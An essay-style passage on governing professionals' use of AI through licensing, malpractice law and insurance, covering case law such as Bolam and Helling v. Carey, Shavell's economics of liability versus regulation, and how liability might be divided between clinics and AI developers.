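# Professional standards bodies and malpractice liability as a means of governing AI use

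## How licensing, malpractice law and insurance govern a profession

Professional regulation is how states, courts and the professions themselves control who may practise medicine, law or accountancy, and what standard their work must meet. It rests on three mechanisms. A licensing body, such as a state medical board or a bar regulator, admits people to the profession and can discipline or remove them. Malpractice law makes professionals pay for the harm their negligent work causes. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions or professional indemnity cover, pays these claims on terms the insurer sets.

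Doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, lawyers use it to draft court papers and accountants use it to search ledgers for errors, all under the same licences and legal duties as before. Haupt (2019) argued in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that regulation of AI advice should start from these existing rules, because they already deal with the underlying problem, which is that clients need the professional's knowledge but often cannot tell good advice from bad. Haupt's main doubt was about discipline, since the threat of a sanction may change how a person behaves but is unlikely to change how software does.

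### One missed diagnosis

Suppose a radiologist in an American hospital reads a 58-year-old man's chest X-ray, overlooks a small nodule and reports the image as normal. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds lung cancer that has spread. The patient can complain to the state medical board, sue the radiologist, or do both.

The board's staff investigate the complaint, and board members, most of them usually doctors, decide how to respond. They apply the state's medical practice act, which lists the grounds for discipline. These grounds do not normally require an injury to a patient, so a board can act against an incompetent or drunken doctor before anyone gets hurt. A board can also decline to act when a patient has been hurt. California's statute, for instance, lists gross negligence, repeated negligent acts and incompetence, and a single ordinary mistake may not meet any of these grounds.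 If the board finds a violation, it can reprimand the radiologist, order supervision, or suspend or revoke the licence, but the patient receives no money.

To get money, the patient has to sue and prove four things: that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that the radiologist breached it, that he suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. Duty is easy to prove here because the radiologist undertook to read his X-ray. To prove breach, he must show that the reading fell below the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law requires. He will almost always need another expert to testify that it did.

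The claim can still fail on causation. Under English law, the patient must show that both breach and causation are more likely than not (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). If a prompt diagnosis would have given him a 70% chance of cure and he now has 20%, the delay probably prevented his recovery. If the figures are 40% and 15%, he would probably not have recovered even with a prompt diagnosis, and under the traditional rule he gets nothing. Many American states allow damages for the lost chance itself, but English courts have refused to do so in medical cases.

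In England a judge decides these questions, while in the United States a jury usually does, unless the parties settle first. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) collects research that should reassure doctors, who tend to fear juries. Doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical reviewers think the patient should have won, and malpractice plaintiffs win verdicts about half as often as other injury plaintiffs.

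The radiologist, meanwhile, has reported the claim to the insurer. The insurer checks whether the claim arrived within the policy period, whether the radiologist reported it promptly and answered the application form honestly, and whether any exclusion applies. If the policy covers the claim, the insurer hires the defence lawyers and pays a settlement or judgment up to the policy limit. It usually also decides whether to settle, though some policies give the doctor a veto. At renewal it can raise the premium, add conditions or refuse cover. Hospitals commonly require proof of insurance, so a doctor whom no insurer will cover may struggle to work even with a licence in good standing. In England a public body, NHS Resolution, takes the insurer's place for claims against National Health Service hospitals and general practices.

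Malpractice claims and disciplinary proceedings can trigger each other. Anyone who pays a malpractice claim on behalf of an individual American doctor must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that licensing boards and hospitals can search. A private settlement can therefore lead to a disciplinary inquiry even if the patient never asked for one.

### Who sets the standard of care

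A court can judge how carefully a radiologist had to look by what radiologists ordinarily do, or by what a reasonable radiologist would do even if most do less. The two standards usually give the same result. When they don't, the choice between them determines whether a whole profession can be negligent at once, which matters when a new tool appears and most practitioners have not yet adopted it.

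Outside the professions, American courts have long preferred reasonable care to custom as the legal standard. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning in time for the tugs to take shelter, but the radios on board, which belonged to the masters personally, were not working. Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs liable. He rejected the defence that the trade did not generally supply radios, because an entire trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". This famous passage went further than the case required, since by his own account there was no custom about radios to overrule. One line equipped its tugs with them and the others left it to their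 crews.

In the twentieth century, American courts adopted a gentler rule for doctors, the customary-care standard. Under it, a doctor who does what colleagues ordinarily do is not negligent, and a jury may not find otherwise. Peters traces the rule to the beliefs that lay jurors should not condemn methods that physicians widely follow, and that doctors will put patients ahead of profit when they set their own norms. Peters thinks the rule is bad policy because it threatens doctors who adopt better methods early and protects those who keep using obsolete ones. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control in diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests, so under a strict custom rule the doctors who skipped those tests were meeting the standard of care.

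English law also defers to doctors, but it does not require them to do what most doctors do. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Medical practice on these precautions varied at the time, and the hospital won. Under the Bolam test, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. Courts apply the test well beyond medicine. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, an entry in a reference service for surveyors, treats it as the measure of negligence in every professional field.

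The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, limited this deference in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A hospital doctor had failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties. She admitted that this was negligent, but maintained that she would not have intubated him even if she had come, and experts backed that choice. The judges held that a court can reject professional opinion that has no logical basis, and that experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. They found the experts' view in this case defensible, and the family lost. The limit has had some effect since. According to Berz, English courts have been willing to examine a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology where a small risk of serious harm made that failure indefensible.

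*Bolam* no longer determines which risks doctors must disclose. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), they must disclose those that a reasonable patient would think significant, whatever their colleagues usually disclose. But the UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that professional opinion still determines which alternative treatments are reasonable enough that a doctor must mention them.

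In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington went further in overriding a profession's own standard than any English court has. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists for years, mostly about her contact lenses, before one of them measured the pressure in her eyes in 1968. She was 32, had glaucoma and had essentially lost her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group has the disease. The jury found for the doctors, but the court reversed. Quoting Learned Hand's opinion in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*, it held that reasonable prudence required the test because it was cheap and harmless and the loss of sight was irreversible. The court itself found the doctors negligent and sent the case back only to decide damages.

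The opinion is troubling even for a reader who likes the result. At that incidence, ophthalmologists would have to test some 25,000 younger patients to find one case, and the majority did not calculate the cost. Justice Utter agreed that Helling should win, but he thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed, and he called the outcome close to liability without fault. The rule still lasted in Washington, where the state supreme court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that it had survived a later statute.

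Elsewhere, American courts have moved away from custom in smaller steps. By Peters's count, about 40% of states used the language of reasonable care by 2000. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements of the common law often influence courts, followed in 2024, when its members approved its first Restatement devoted to medical malpractice. Section 5 defines the standard as the level of skill, knowledge and care that is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Custom is evidence of that standard but no longer defines it. Nikolic explains in *Regarded as Competent* (2026) that following a common practice no longer protects a doctor if physicians themselves regard it as deficient, and that using an innovation peers find reasonable does not make a doctor liable merely because it is unusual.

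Jurors still do not set the standard. Hall (2025), one of the Restatement's drafters, insists in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that the tugboat principle does not fully apply to professionals, and that a jury may not second-guess them where they agree on how to do something. The drafters included an example, close to Helling's case, of a patient who makes a common-sense argument about costs and benefits, offers no expert testimony, and loses.

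The Restatement's treatment of clinical guidelines has proved more contentious. In Hall's example, a doctor follows a federal task force's advice that low-risk women need a mammogram only every two years, and a patient turns out to have advanced breast cancer 20 months after her last one. The doctor can offer the guideline to a jury as sufficient evidence of competent care, but the patient cannot prove negligence merely by showing that another body recommends annual screening. Two prominent plaintiffs' lawyers, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, call this unfair. Hall replies that several approaches may be competent at once, so following one of them is a defence, while departing from one is only weak evidence of negligence. That seems right, but it does not resolve a harder case that Nikolic raises, in which a respectable minority keeps using a method after strong evidence has turned against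 it. The Restatement lists the state of medical knowledge as relevant but gives little guidance on whether it outweighs professional acceptance.

Courts don't have to adopt any of this. New York's highest court has called customary practice the touchstone of malpractice analysis. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) warns physicians that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

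### Patients, clients and investors

Each profession has its own authorities, and in accountancy the work of licensing and the work of inspecting audits fall largely to different ones.

| Profession | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | State medical boards | General Medical Council; the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service hears serious cases |
| Law | State supreme courts, usually acting through a bar or disciplinary office; the American Bar Association drafts model rules | In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board |
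| Accountancy | State boards of accountancy; the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors of listed companies | Chartered bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales; the Financial Reporting Council oversees audit |

Doctors owe their duties mainly to patients and lawyers mainly to clients, though the relationship starts more easily in medicine. Courts have found that a doctor took on a patient simply by making an appointment, whereas lawyers rarely begin without an explicit understanding, as Hall notes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*. Lawyers also owe duties to the court, and a lawyer who misleads a judge can face sanctions even if the client loses nothing.

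The company under audit pays the auditors, but the people who rely on their report are largely investors and lenders who have no contract with them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent, and had supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to others. A finance company that relied on the certificate lost money it had lent to the importer. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim but left open a claim for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single careless mistake would otherwise expose accountants to claims of any size from people they had never heard of.

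The House of Lords came to much the same view in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had relied on the electronics company Fidelity's audited accounts when taking it over, and alleged that they showed a profit when Fidelity had made a loss. The judges held that a statutory audit exists so that the shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, and that the auditor owes no duty of care to someone deciding whether to buy shares.

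Many American states let investors sue an auditor for negligence if they belong to a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the report, and federal securities statutes give buyers of shares separate rights. Even so, an investor who relies on a careless audit has a much harder time in court than a patient whose doctor missed a tumour, and public inspectors bear more of the burden of keeping auditors careful.

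## The economic theory of liability and regulation

Economic theory offers a reason why patients rely mainly on lawsuits while investors rely more on public inspectors. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of making people careful. Under liability, people choose their own precautions and pay for the harm they cause. Under regulation, regulators prescribe the precautions and penalise anyone who skips one, even if nobody gets hurt.

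In Shavell's analysis, the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors. Liability works well when the people creating a risk know more about it than a public authority does, because it leaves the decisions to them. It works badly when those people could not pay for all the harm they cause, or when victims might not sue. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must check careful and careless firms alike.

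A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the example of someone cutting down a tree in the backyard. No authority could know how likely the tree is to hit the neighbour's garage, and the neighbour will know whom to sue, so liability suits this case. Governments regulate dams and carcinogens directly because a collapsing dam can cause more damage than its owner can pay for, and a worker with lung cancer may never find out what caused it. Shavell claimed only a rough match between the theory and actual law, since interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

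### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to read scans. It could pay a radiologist $50,000 a year to check every reading, which would cut the annual chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm would fall by $100,000 a year, twice what the checks cost, so the clinic ought to pay for them. Under strict liability, the clinic must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it will hire the radiologist if it can pay in full and the victims always sue.

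But if the clinic and its insurance can pay only $2 million, a $10 million judgment costs the clinic no more than a $2 million one. The checks then save it 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, so it does without them. The result is the same if the clinic can pay in full but victims sue in only one case in five. If both conditions hold, the checks save it only $4,000.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that injurers who are judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages, take too little care and engage in activities they should avoid altogether. A power company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company stands to lose only the $100 million. Similarly, a clinic that couldn't pay for all the harm an AI tool might cause could adopt the tool even if no amount of checking made it worth the risk.

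Compulsory insurance can encourage care. The clinic may not choose to buy $10 million of cover, because four-fifths of the premium would go towards losses that it could never have paid itself. Suppose the law makes it buy full cover, and the insurer can see whether a radiologist checks the scans. A fair premium is then $200,000 without the checks and $100,000 with them, so the clinic pays for the checks. If the insurer cannot see whether the scans are checked, the premium is the same either way, and the clinic loses even the $20,000 reduction in expected liability that the checks would have brought it without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirmed that the effect of compulsory cover on care depends on what insurers can observe, and warned that such requirements may also shut out some firms with few assets that ought to be operating.

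Malpractice law gives a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because a clinic that meets the standard of care pays no damages. If the standard requires the checks, the $2 million clinic can eliminate its 2% risk of losing everything by paying for them, which saves it an expected $40,000. That is still less than the $50,000 the checks cost. In this example, a negligence rule such as malpractice makes the checks worth paying for once the clinic can pay $2.5 million in damages, while strict liability does so only once it can pay $5 million.

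### What a safety rule changes

A rule requiring the checks works regardless of the clinic's wealth or its patients' willingness to sue, as long as inspectors can verify the checks and the clinic fears the penalty. The clinic then spends the $50,000, and expected harm falls by $100,000.

The regulator, however, has to write one rule for clinics it knows little about. Suppose some of them use the tool only on low-stakes scans, where the worst error would cost $2 million. At these clinics, the checks prevent $20,000 of expected harm but cost $50,000, so the rule wastes $30,000 a year at each of them while gaining $50,000 at each of the others. The rule produces a net benefit only if fewer than five in eight clinics are low-stakes.

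The regulator can also choose the wrong precaution. If the radiologists tend to accept the machine's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), the checks could cost $50,000 and prevent almost nothing, and every clinic would have to keep paying for them until somebody changed the rule.

Enforcement costs also differ. If a hundred clinics face these odds, an inspector has to visit all of them, while a court examines only one or two a year. Shavell (2012) concluded from a similar comparison that courts should examine conduct in more detail than regulators do, because they examine it much less often. Detailed review suits professional work, where the same reading of a scan can be careful or careless depending on what the doctor knew about the patient.

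### Doctors, lawyers, auditors and developers

Shavell wrote about accidents in general. The table applies the four tests to the three professions and to developers, the companies that build AI systems.

| | Knowledge of the risk | Ability to pay | Chance of a suit | Administrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Knows the patient, as no regulator could | Usually good, up to the policy limit | Low when patients cannot tell an error from the course of the illness | Suits are expensive, but nobody could inspect every consultation |
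| Law firm | Knows the client and the case | Usually good, except on very large deals | Moderate: opponents and judges read court papers, but few outsiders see private advice | Courts catch some errors while doing their ordinary work |
| Audit firm | Knows the accounts, though inspectors can compare many audits | Doubtful if a large listed company collapses | Low for most investors | Inspection is practical because few firms audit large companies |
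| AI developer | Knows the model, but less about how each professional uses it | Good for ordinary claims at large companies, poor at many start-ups | Low: victims may not learn that AI played a part, and the professional is easier to sue | One inspection can cover thousands of users, but rules date quickly |

Doctors and law firms are the best candidates for liability, mostly because of what they know. Liability is weaker for doctors when patients are unlikely to sue, and AI could make suits even less likely if patients cannot tell whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Audit firms are less able to pay damages and less likely to be sued, which is consistent with the larger role of inspectors in accountancy.

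The developer is the hardest to place. It knows how it trained and tested its model, which argues for liability, but it doesn't know the patient. The regulator sometimes knows something about the danger that the other parties do not. Shavell assumed this in an extension of the joint-use model, and found that regulation becomes more useful when the parties underestimate the risk. A health regulator that collected error reports from hundreds of hospitals might notice that a tool misses a certain kind of tumour long before any single doctor could. The developer might notice too if the hospitals shared their reports with it. Ability to pay also depends on the size of the harm, since a catastrophe could exceed the assets of even the largest developer.

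### Complements and substitutes

Shavell's model shows why it is often better to use both liability and regulation, which economists once tended to treat as alternatives, recommending whichever was cheaper to run. In the model, each party knows the harm *h* it might cause, but the regulator knows only how these harms vary across parties. If a party spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The social cost is *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, and ideally each party would minimise it. A party with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, instead minimises *x + p(x)q·min(h, y)*. It ignores harm that it cannot pay for or that no one sues over, so it spends too little on care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*.

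A regulator who relies on a rule alone and cannot tell the parties apart does best by requiring the level of care that suits the average risk, which is too high for low-risk parties and too low for high-risk ones. When the regulator combines the rule with liability, each party takes the level of care the rule requires or the level that fear of a suit would lead it to choose, whichever is higher. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the parties who could do the most damage exceed it without being required to.

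In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires $86.12 of care from everyone. If the parties have assets of $80,000 and are sued 90% of the time, the best standard to combine with liability falls to $70, and it affects only those who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If their assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing. If everyone can pay in full and victims always sue, no standard is needed.

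The licensed professions already resemble the mixed case. A licence sets a minimum that nearly all practitioners meet, and malpractice law requires more of them in particular situations. Following a regulator's rule does not normally protect practitioners from a negligence claim, and under this model it should not.

The argument so far applies only when injurers cannot pay or are not sued. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) gives a different reason for combining liability with regulation, which applies even to a rich defendant who is certain to be sued. In the paper's model, a firm does not know exactly how much care a court will demand. Extra care makes an accident less likely and also makes the court less likely to find the firm negligent if one happens.

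When the legal standard is very uncertain, a careless firm has a fair chance of escaping liability, and a little more care hardly improves that chance, so the firm takes too little care. A firm that knows the standard almost exactly takes too much, because a small extra margin makes it nearly safe from liability. A minimum safety rule therefore helps when the standard is very uncertain and makes matters worse when firms are already overcautious. Even where a rule helps, the regulator should normally set it below the ideal level of care, because the remaining fear of liability pushes firms above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that this argument needed a mild extra assumption, which they supplied.

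Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of great uncertainty. Doctors who use AI today face similar uncertainty because courts have barely begun to say how thoroughly they must check its output. A modest rule from a medical board could help now but become a burden later, once judges have settled the question and cautious doctors are already doing more than it requires.

Another reason to use both liability and regulation in medicine is that damages cannot fully compensate a patient for death or serious injury, so negligence law alone gives doctors too little incentive to take care. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that a safety rule can then support a higher and more efficient negligence standard. This matters less for lawyers and accountants, whose mistakes mostly cost money.

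Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, make a serious case for letting regulation replace liability. They argue that court errors make litigation unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. Society loses if the activity is worth more to the public than to the firm. They conclude that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability entirely and at other times only reduce the penalty. The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the US Senate, would give AI developers a safe harbour of this general kind. The argument requires a regulator who can identify dangerous firms in advance, which is hard when AI tools change every few months. If the regulator gets it wrong, the safe harbour removes the lawsuits that might have revealed the mistake.

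### Dividing liability between developer and professional

In the example so far, only the clinic could reduce the risk. Now suppose that a hundred such clinics use the same tool without having a radiologist check the readings. For $2 million, the developer could improve the tool enough to cut each clinic's annual chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 1.5%, which would prevent $5 million of expected harm in the first year. If the clinics bear all the liability, the developer saves nothing in damages by improving the tool. Making the developer bear it all instead would leave the clinics with no reason to pay for a radiologist.

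Dividing damages between the clinic and the developer can leave the clinic with too little incentive to check the scans. A clinic that can pay in full but owes only 40% of each judgment saves $40,000 by checking, less than the checks cost. A court can avoid this by holding each party to its own standard of care, so that whichever one falls short pays for the whole loss. But then the court has to decide how much testing a careful developer would have done, and with so few precedents the developer faces the kind of uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues describe.

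Supporters of leaving liability with the professional can reply that the market will pass the cost back to the developer. Clinics that expect to pay for the tool's mistakes will prefer a safer tool. Each should be willing to pay up to $50,000 more for this improvement, so the developer could earn up to $5 million in extra revenue by spending $2 million. A clinic could also insist on an indemnity, a promise by the developer to reimburse it for claims that the tool causes.

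This reply is a good one if three conditions hold. First, the clinics must expect to bear the loss themselves. If each can pay only $2 million, or victims sue only one time in five, the improvement is worth $10,000 to each clinic and $1 million to all of them, and the developer will not make it. Second, the clinics must be able to recognise the safer tool. A clinic that expects one disaster every 50 years cannot learn from its own experience that the rate has dropped to one every 67, so it needs published test results or an insurer who has compared the products. Third, the clinics need a rival supplier or enough bargaining power to change the contract, and a small practice signing standard terms does not have that power. Even if a clinic obtains an indemnity, it is worth no more than the developer can pay.

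Where professionals cannot pay damages in full, economic theory supports making the developer cover the shortfall. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey, cites a result by Hay and Spier that such residual liability leads to efficient care, ignoring litigation costs. In the example, the clinics would pay the first $2 million of each loss and the developer would pay the other $8 million. The improvement would then save the developer $4 million in expected damages, and the clinics would pay $1 million more for it, so the developer would again gain the full $5 million. The developer would also have a reason to require checks by a radiologist as a condition of sale.

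Malpractice law also weakens the argument that clinics' demand for better tools will push developers to improve them, even when a clinic has plenty of money. A clinic that checks its scans with due care owes nothing for the errors it still misses, so a better tool would not reduce the damages it pays. It might pay more for a tool that needed less checking, or for a more accurate one if courts treated choosing a poor tool as negligent. Otherwise patients bear the remaining losses, and neither the clinic nor the developer has a financial reason to prevent them.

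## What malpractice law implies for professionals who use, ignore or follow AI

How much of the loss falls on patients depends largely on what the standard of care requires of a professional who has an AI tool. Courts have given little guidance so far. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports little case law on the duty of care, causation or how to divide liability when patients blame an AI tool for an injury. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, made a similar point in a July 2026 foreword quoted in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). Lawyers therefore have to predict most of the answers from older malpractice cases.

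### Eight outcomes for one migraine patient

American health-law scholars use a hypothetical patient to work out what happens when a doctor and an AI system disagree. She has chronic migraines, and the usual drug has moderate, well-known side effects. Regulators have approved a newer drug only for a different use in cancer patients. Observational studies suggest it might work much better for migraine, but it can have severe side effects, so the profession discourages that use. The doctor enters the patient's details in the electronic health record, and an AI system built into it recommends one of the two drugs. The recommendation may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or reject it.

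| AI recommends | Right for her? | Doctor's response | She takes | Result | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | Yes | Follows | Usual drug | Recovers | No |
| Usual drug | Yes | Rejects | New drug | Injured | Probably |
| Usual drug | No | Follows | Usual drug | Injured | Probably not |
| Usual drug | No | Rejects | New drug | Recovers | No |
| New drug | Yes | Follows | New drug | Recovers | No |
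| New drug | Yes | Rejects | Usual drug | Injured | Probably not, for now |
| New drug | No | Follows | New drug | Injured | Probably, for now |
| New drug | No | Rejects | Usual drug | Recovers | No |

A doctor who prescribes a new drug instead of the usual one faces liability only if it injures the patient, because a patient who recovers has no damage to sue over. Prescribing the usual drug meets the standard of care even if the drug doesn't work. The AI's advice does not change either result. Doctors who fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to listen to the AI when it confirms the usual treatment and to ignore it otherwise. An AI used this way can save time, but it cannot improve on ordinary practice.

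This caution could do a lot of harm. Suppose the new drug is the better choice for 30 of every 100 such patients, and the AI picks the right drug 90% of the time both for those 30 and for the other 70. If the doctor prescribes the usual drug to everyone, 30 patients get the wrong treatment and none of them has a good claim. If the doctor always follows the AI, only ten get the wrong treatment, but seven of those took the new drug and could probably sue.

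Some American courts may be more lenient with the second doctor than those in the table. In courts that follow the 2024 Restatement, the doctor could call experts to testify that competent colleagues also trust the tool.

The two results marked "for now" could reverse as AI enters ordinary practice. A doctor might then escape liability for following a mistaken recommendation of the new drug, and incur it for rejecting a correct one. The first change will probably come sooner, because many American states have a respectable-minority (or "two schools of thought") doctrine, which protects doctors who use a method that a respectable minority of the profession accepts. Once such a minority trusts an AI tool, the doctrine protects doctors who follow it as well as those who practise the old way. Doctors may be free to follow AI long before any court requires them to, and mock jurors already tend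 to excuse doctors who follow it.

Until then, early adopters carry the risk. The surgeons in a Medical Economics (2025) report did not consider AI part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. The change will probably come one task at a time. An AI that reads mammograms could become standard while one that chooses migraine drugs remains experimental. Regulatory approval and clinical guidelines will influence the experts who testify about each.

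### Whether doctors will have to use AI

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once AI diagnoses better than doctors do, existing malpractice law would force doctors to use it by making machine diagnosis the standard of care. They did not welcome this. Radiologists' pay might fall at first, which would make replacing them less urgent. In the longer run, Froomkin and colleagues expected demand for a specialty such as radiology to shrink to near zero, and medical students who cared about salary to choose other fields. If the machine's accuracy then declined because patients or treatments had changed, few doctors would have the skill to notice or correct it. Froomkin and colleagues therefore proposed rewriting the standard of care so that physicians keep a meaningful role in diagnosis.

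How soon professionals have a duty to use AI depends on whether courts or the profession set the standard of care. A court that reasoned as the Washington judges did in the glaucoma case *Helling v. Carey* could immediately require a cheap, harmless and accurate tool, regardless of the profession's custom. Where custom still governs, most doctors would have to adopt the tool first, and the respectable-minority doctrine would then protect the rest for years. Malpractice law has usually been too slow to force a profession to adopt a new technology.

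 The skills could still disappear without any legal duty, if hospitals stopped hiring radiologists simply because software cost less.

Berz argues that accuracy alone cannot create a duty under English law. In her framework, doctors have a duty to use a diagnostic tool only if regulators have approved it and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the National Health Service, has endorsed it. Doctors must also be able to learn what the tool was built for, what data it was trained on and where it fails. They have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it. Once these conditions hold, a doctor who declines to use the tool must explain why. Good reasons would include a patient's informed refusal or a patient unlike those the tool was designed for, but general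 unease about AI would not be enough.

Berz acknowledges that AI can outperform doctors, citing Microsoft's diagnostic system, which reached up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced doctors scored less than a quarter of that. But she worries that averages can hide failures. A tool may do worse on kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, and one set of stress tests found hospital models that missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She also cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems beat 85% of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI did better still, because people and AI made different mistakes. This gives some support to Froomkin and colleagues' wish to keep physicians involved, at least while they improve the result.

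Two of Berz's arguments are weaker. She points out that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor in court. This helps an excellent radiologist, but it should not help one whom the tool clearly outperforms, because English law measures everyone against a reasonably competent practitioner. Her demand for an intelligible explanation is also debatable, since doctors prescribe drugs that trials have shown to work without knowing exactly how they work. Berz replies that drug approval offers stronger assurance than AI certification does today. That is a good reason to insist on better trials, but it does not show that a tool that has passed them also needs an explanation. Her analysis also leaves out generative AI, including the chatbots that some doctors now consult.

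Doctors who follow an endorsed tool are in a strong legal position but could still be found negligent. In Berz's example, a tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor orders no further tests, and the delay does irreversible harm. Relying on a tool that NICE recommends would normally be reasonable, but it might be negligent if the doctor used the tool outside its intended purpose or ignored symptoms that contradicted it.

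Doctors also have to understand what a result means. Berz describes a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. If ten women in a thousand have cancer, the test flags nine of them and about 89 healthy women, so a woman with a positive result has about a 9% chance of having cancer. A doctor who told her the chance was 90% would have misinterpreted the result of an accurate test.

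The outcome of many of these cases may depend on records. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the English Court of Appeal viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take noise measurements the law required. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital similarly if it failed in a duty to preserve an AI system's output. The argument is much weaker without such a duty. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), for example, the judge declined to infer anything from a missing call log.

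### The UK legal statement

English lawyers now have semi-official guidance on many of these points. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos chairs and the Ministry of Justice supports, published its final legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, considers only accidental harms. It concludes that existing law can resolve most disputes and that England needs no new liability regime for AI. It does not bind any court, though English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

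The taskforce treats AI as another tool that professionals must use with reasonable care and skill. What this involves depends on the profession, the task and the situation. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, professionals can fall short by, for example, adopting an untested system without proper checks, entering a client's confidential information into an insecure one, or failing to oversee an AI system's output. They should also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works.

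Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that professionals who do not understand an AI tool may find it hard to argue that they used it carefully. Haupt's *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) makes the related point that a licence shows a doctor can practise medicine, but a technologically illiterate doctor may still be unfit to supervise an AI.

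The taskforce also accepts that failing to use AI can be negligent. One of its examples is a radiologist who ignores a system that finds tumours effectively. The radiologist would still have a defence under *Bolam* if a responsible body of colleagues also did not use the system, but under *Bolitho* their reasons must withstand logical analysis. Those reasons will become harder to defend as evidence for a tool accumulates, so an English court could recognise a duty to use it before most radiologists had adopted it.

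The other example is a solicitor with a large commercial case who never advises the client to consider using AI to review documents. The duty to advise is modest, since the solicitor only has to raise the option and let the client decide. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* predicts that using AI will not generally be mandatory for now, and that courts will ask whether it would have materially improved the quality, speed or cost of the work.

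Even a patient who proves negligence may struggle to prove causation. If a radiologist should have used an AI system but didn't, the patient must show what would probably have happened with proper care, and Clyde & Co warn that it may be hard to reproduce what the system would have generated. The developer may have updated it several times before the trial. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the rule of material contribution, under which a claimant can sometimes succeed by proving that negligence contributed significantly to the damage. The patient's position is harder if the doctor used the tool reasonably but its answer was wrong, because the claim against the doctor then fails and the patient has to look for another defendant.

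### Lawyers and auditors

The migraine analysis fits lawyers less well than doctors, because lawyers can check more of an AI's advice before acting on it. A lawyer can check that a case exists, whereas a doctor cannot know in advance whether a drug will suit a patient. "The AI recommended it" is therefore a weaker excuse for a lawyer. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of a barrister who breaches the duty of care by leaving invented authorities in written submissions.

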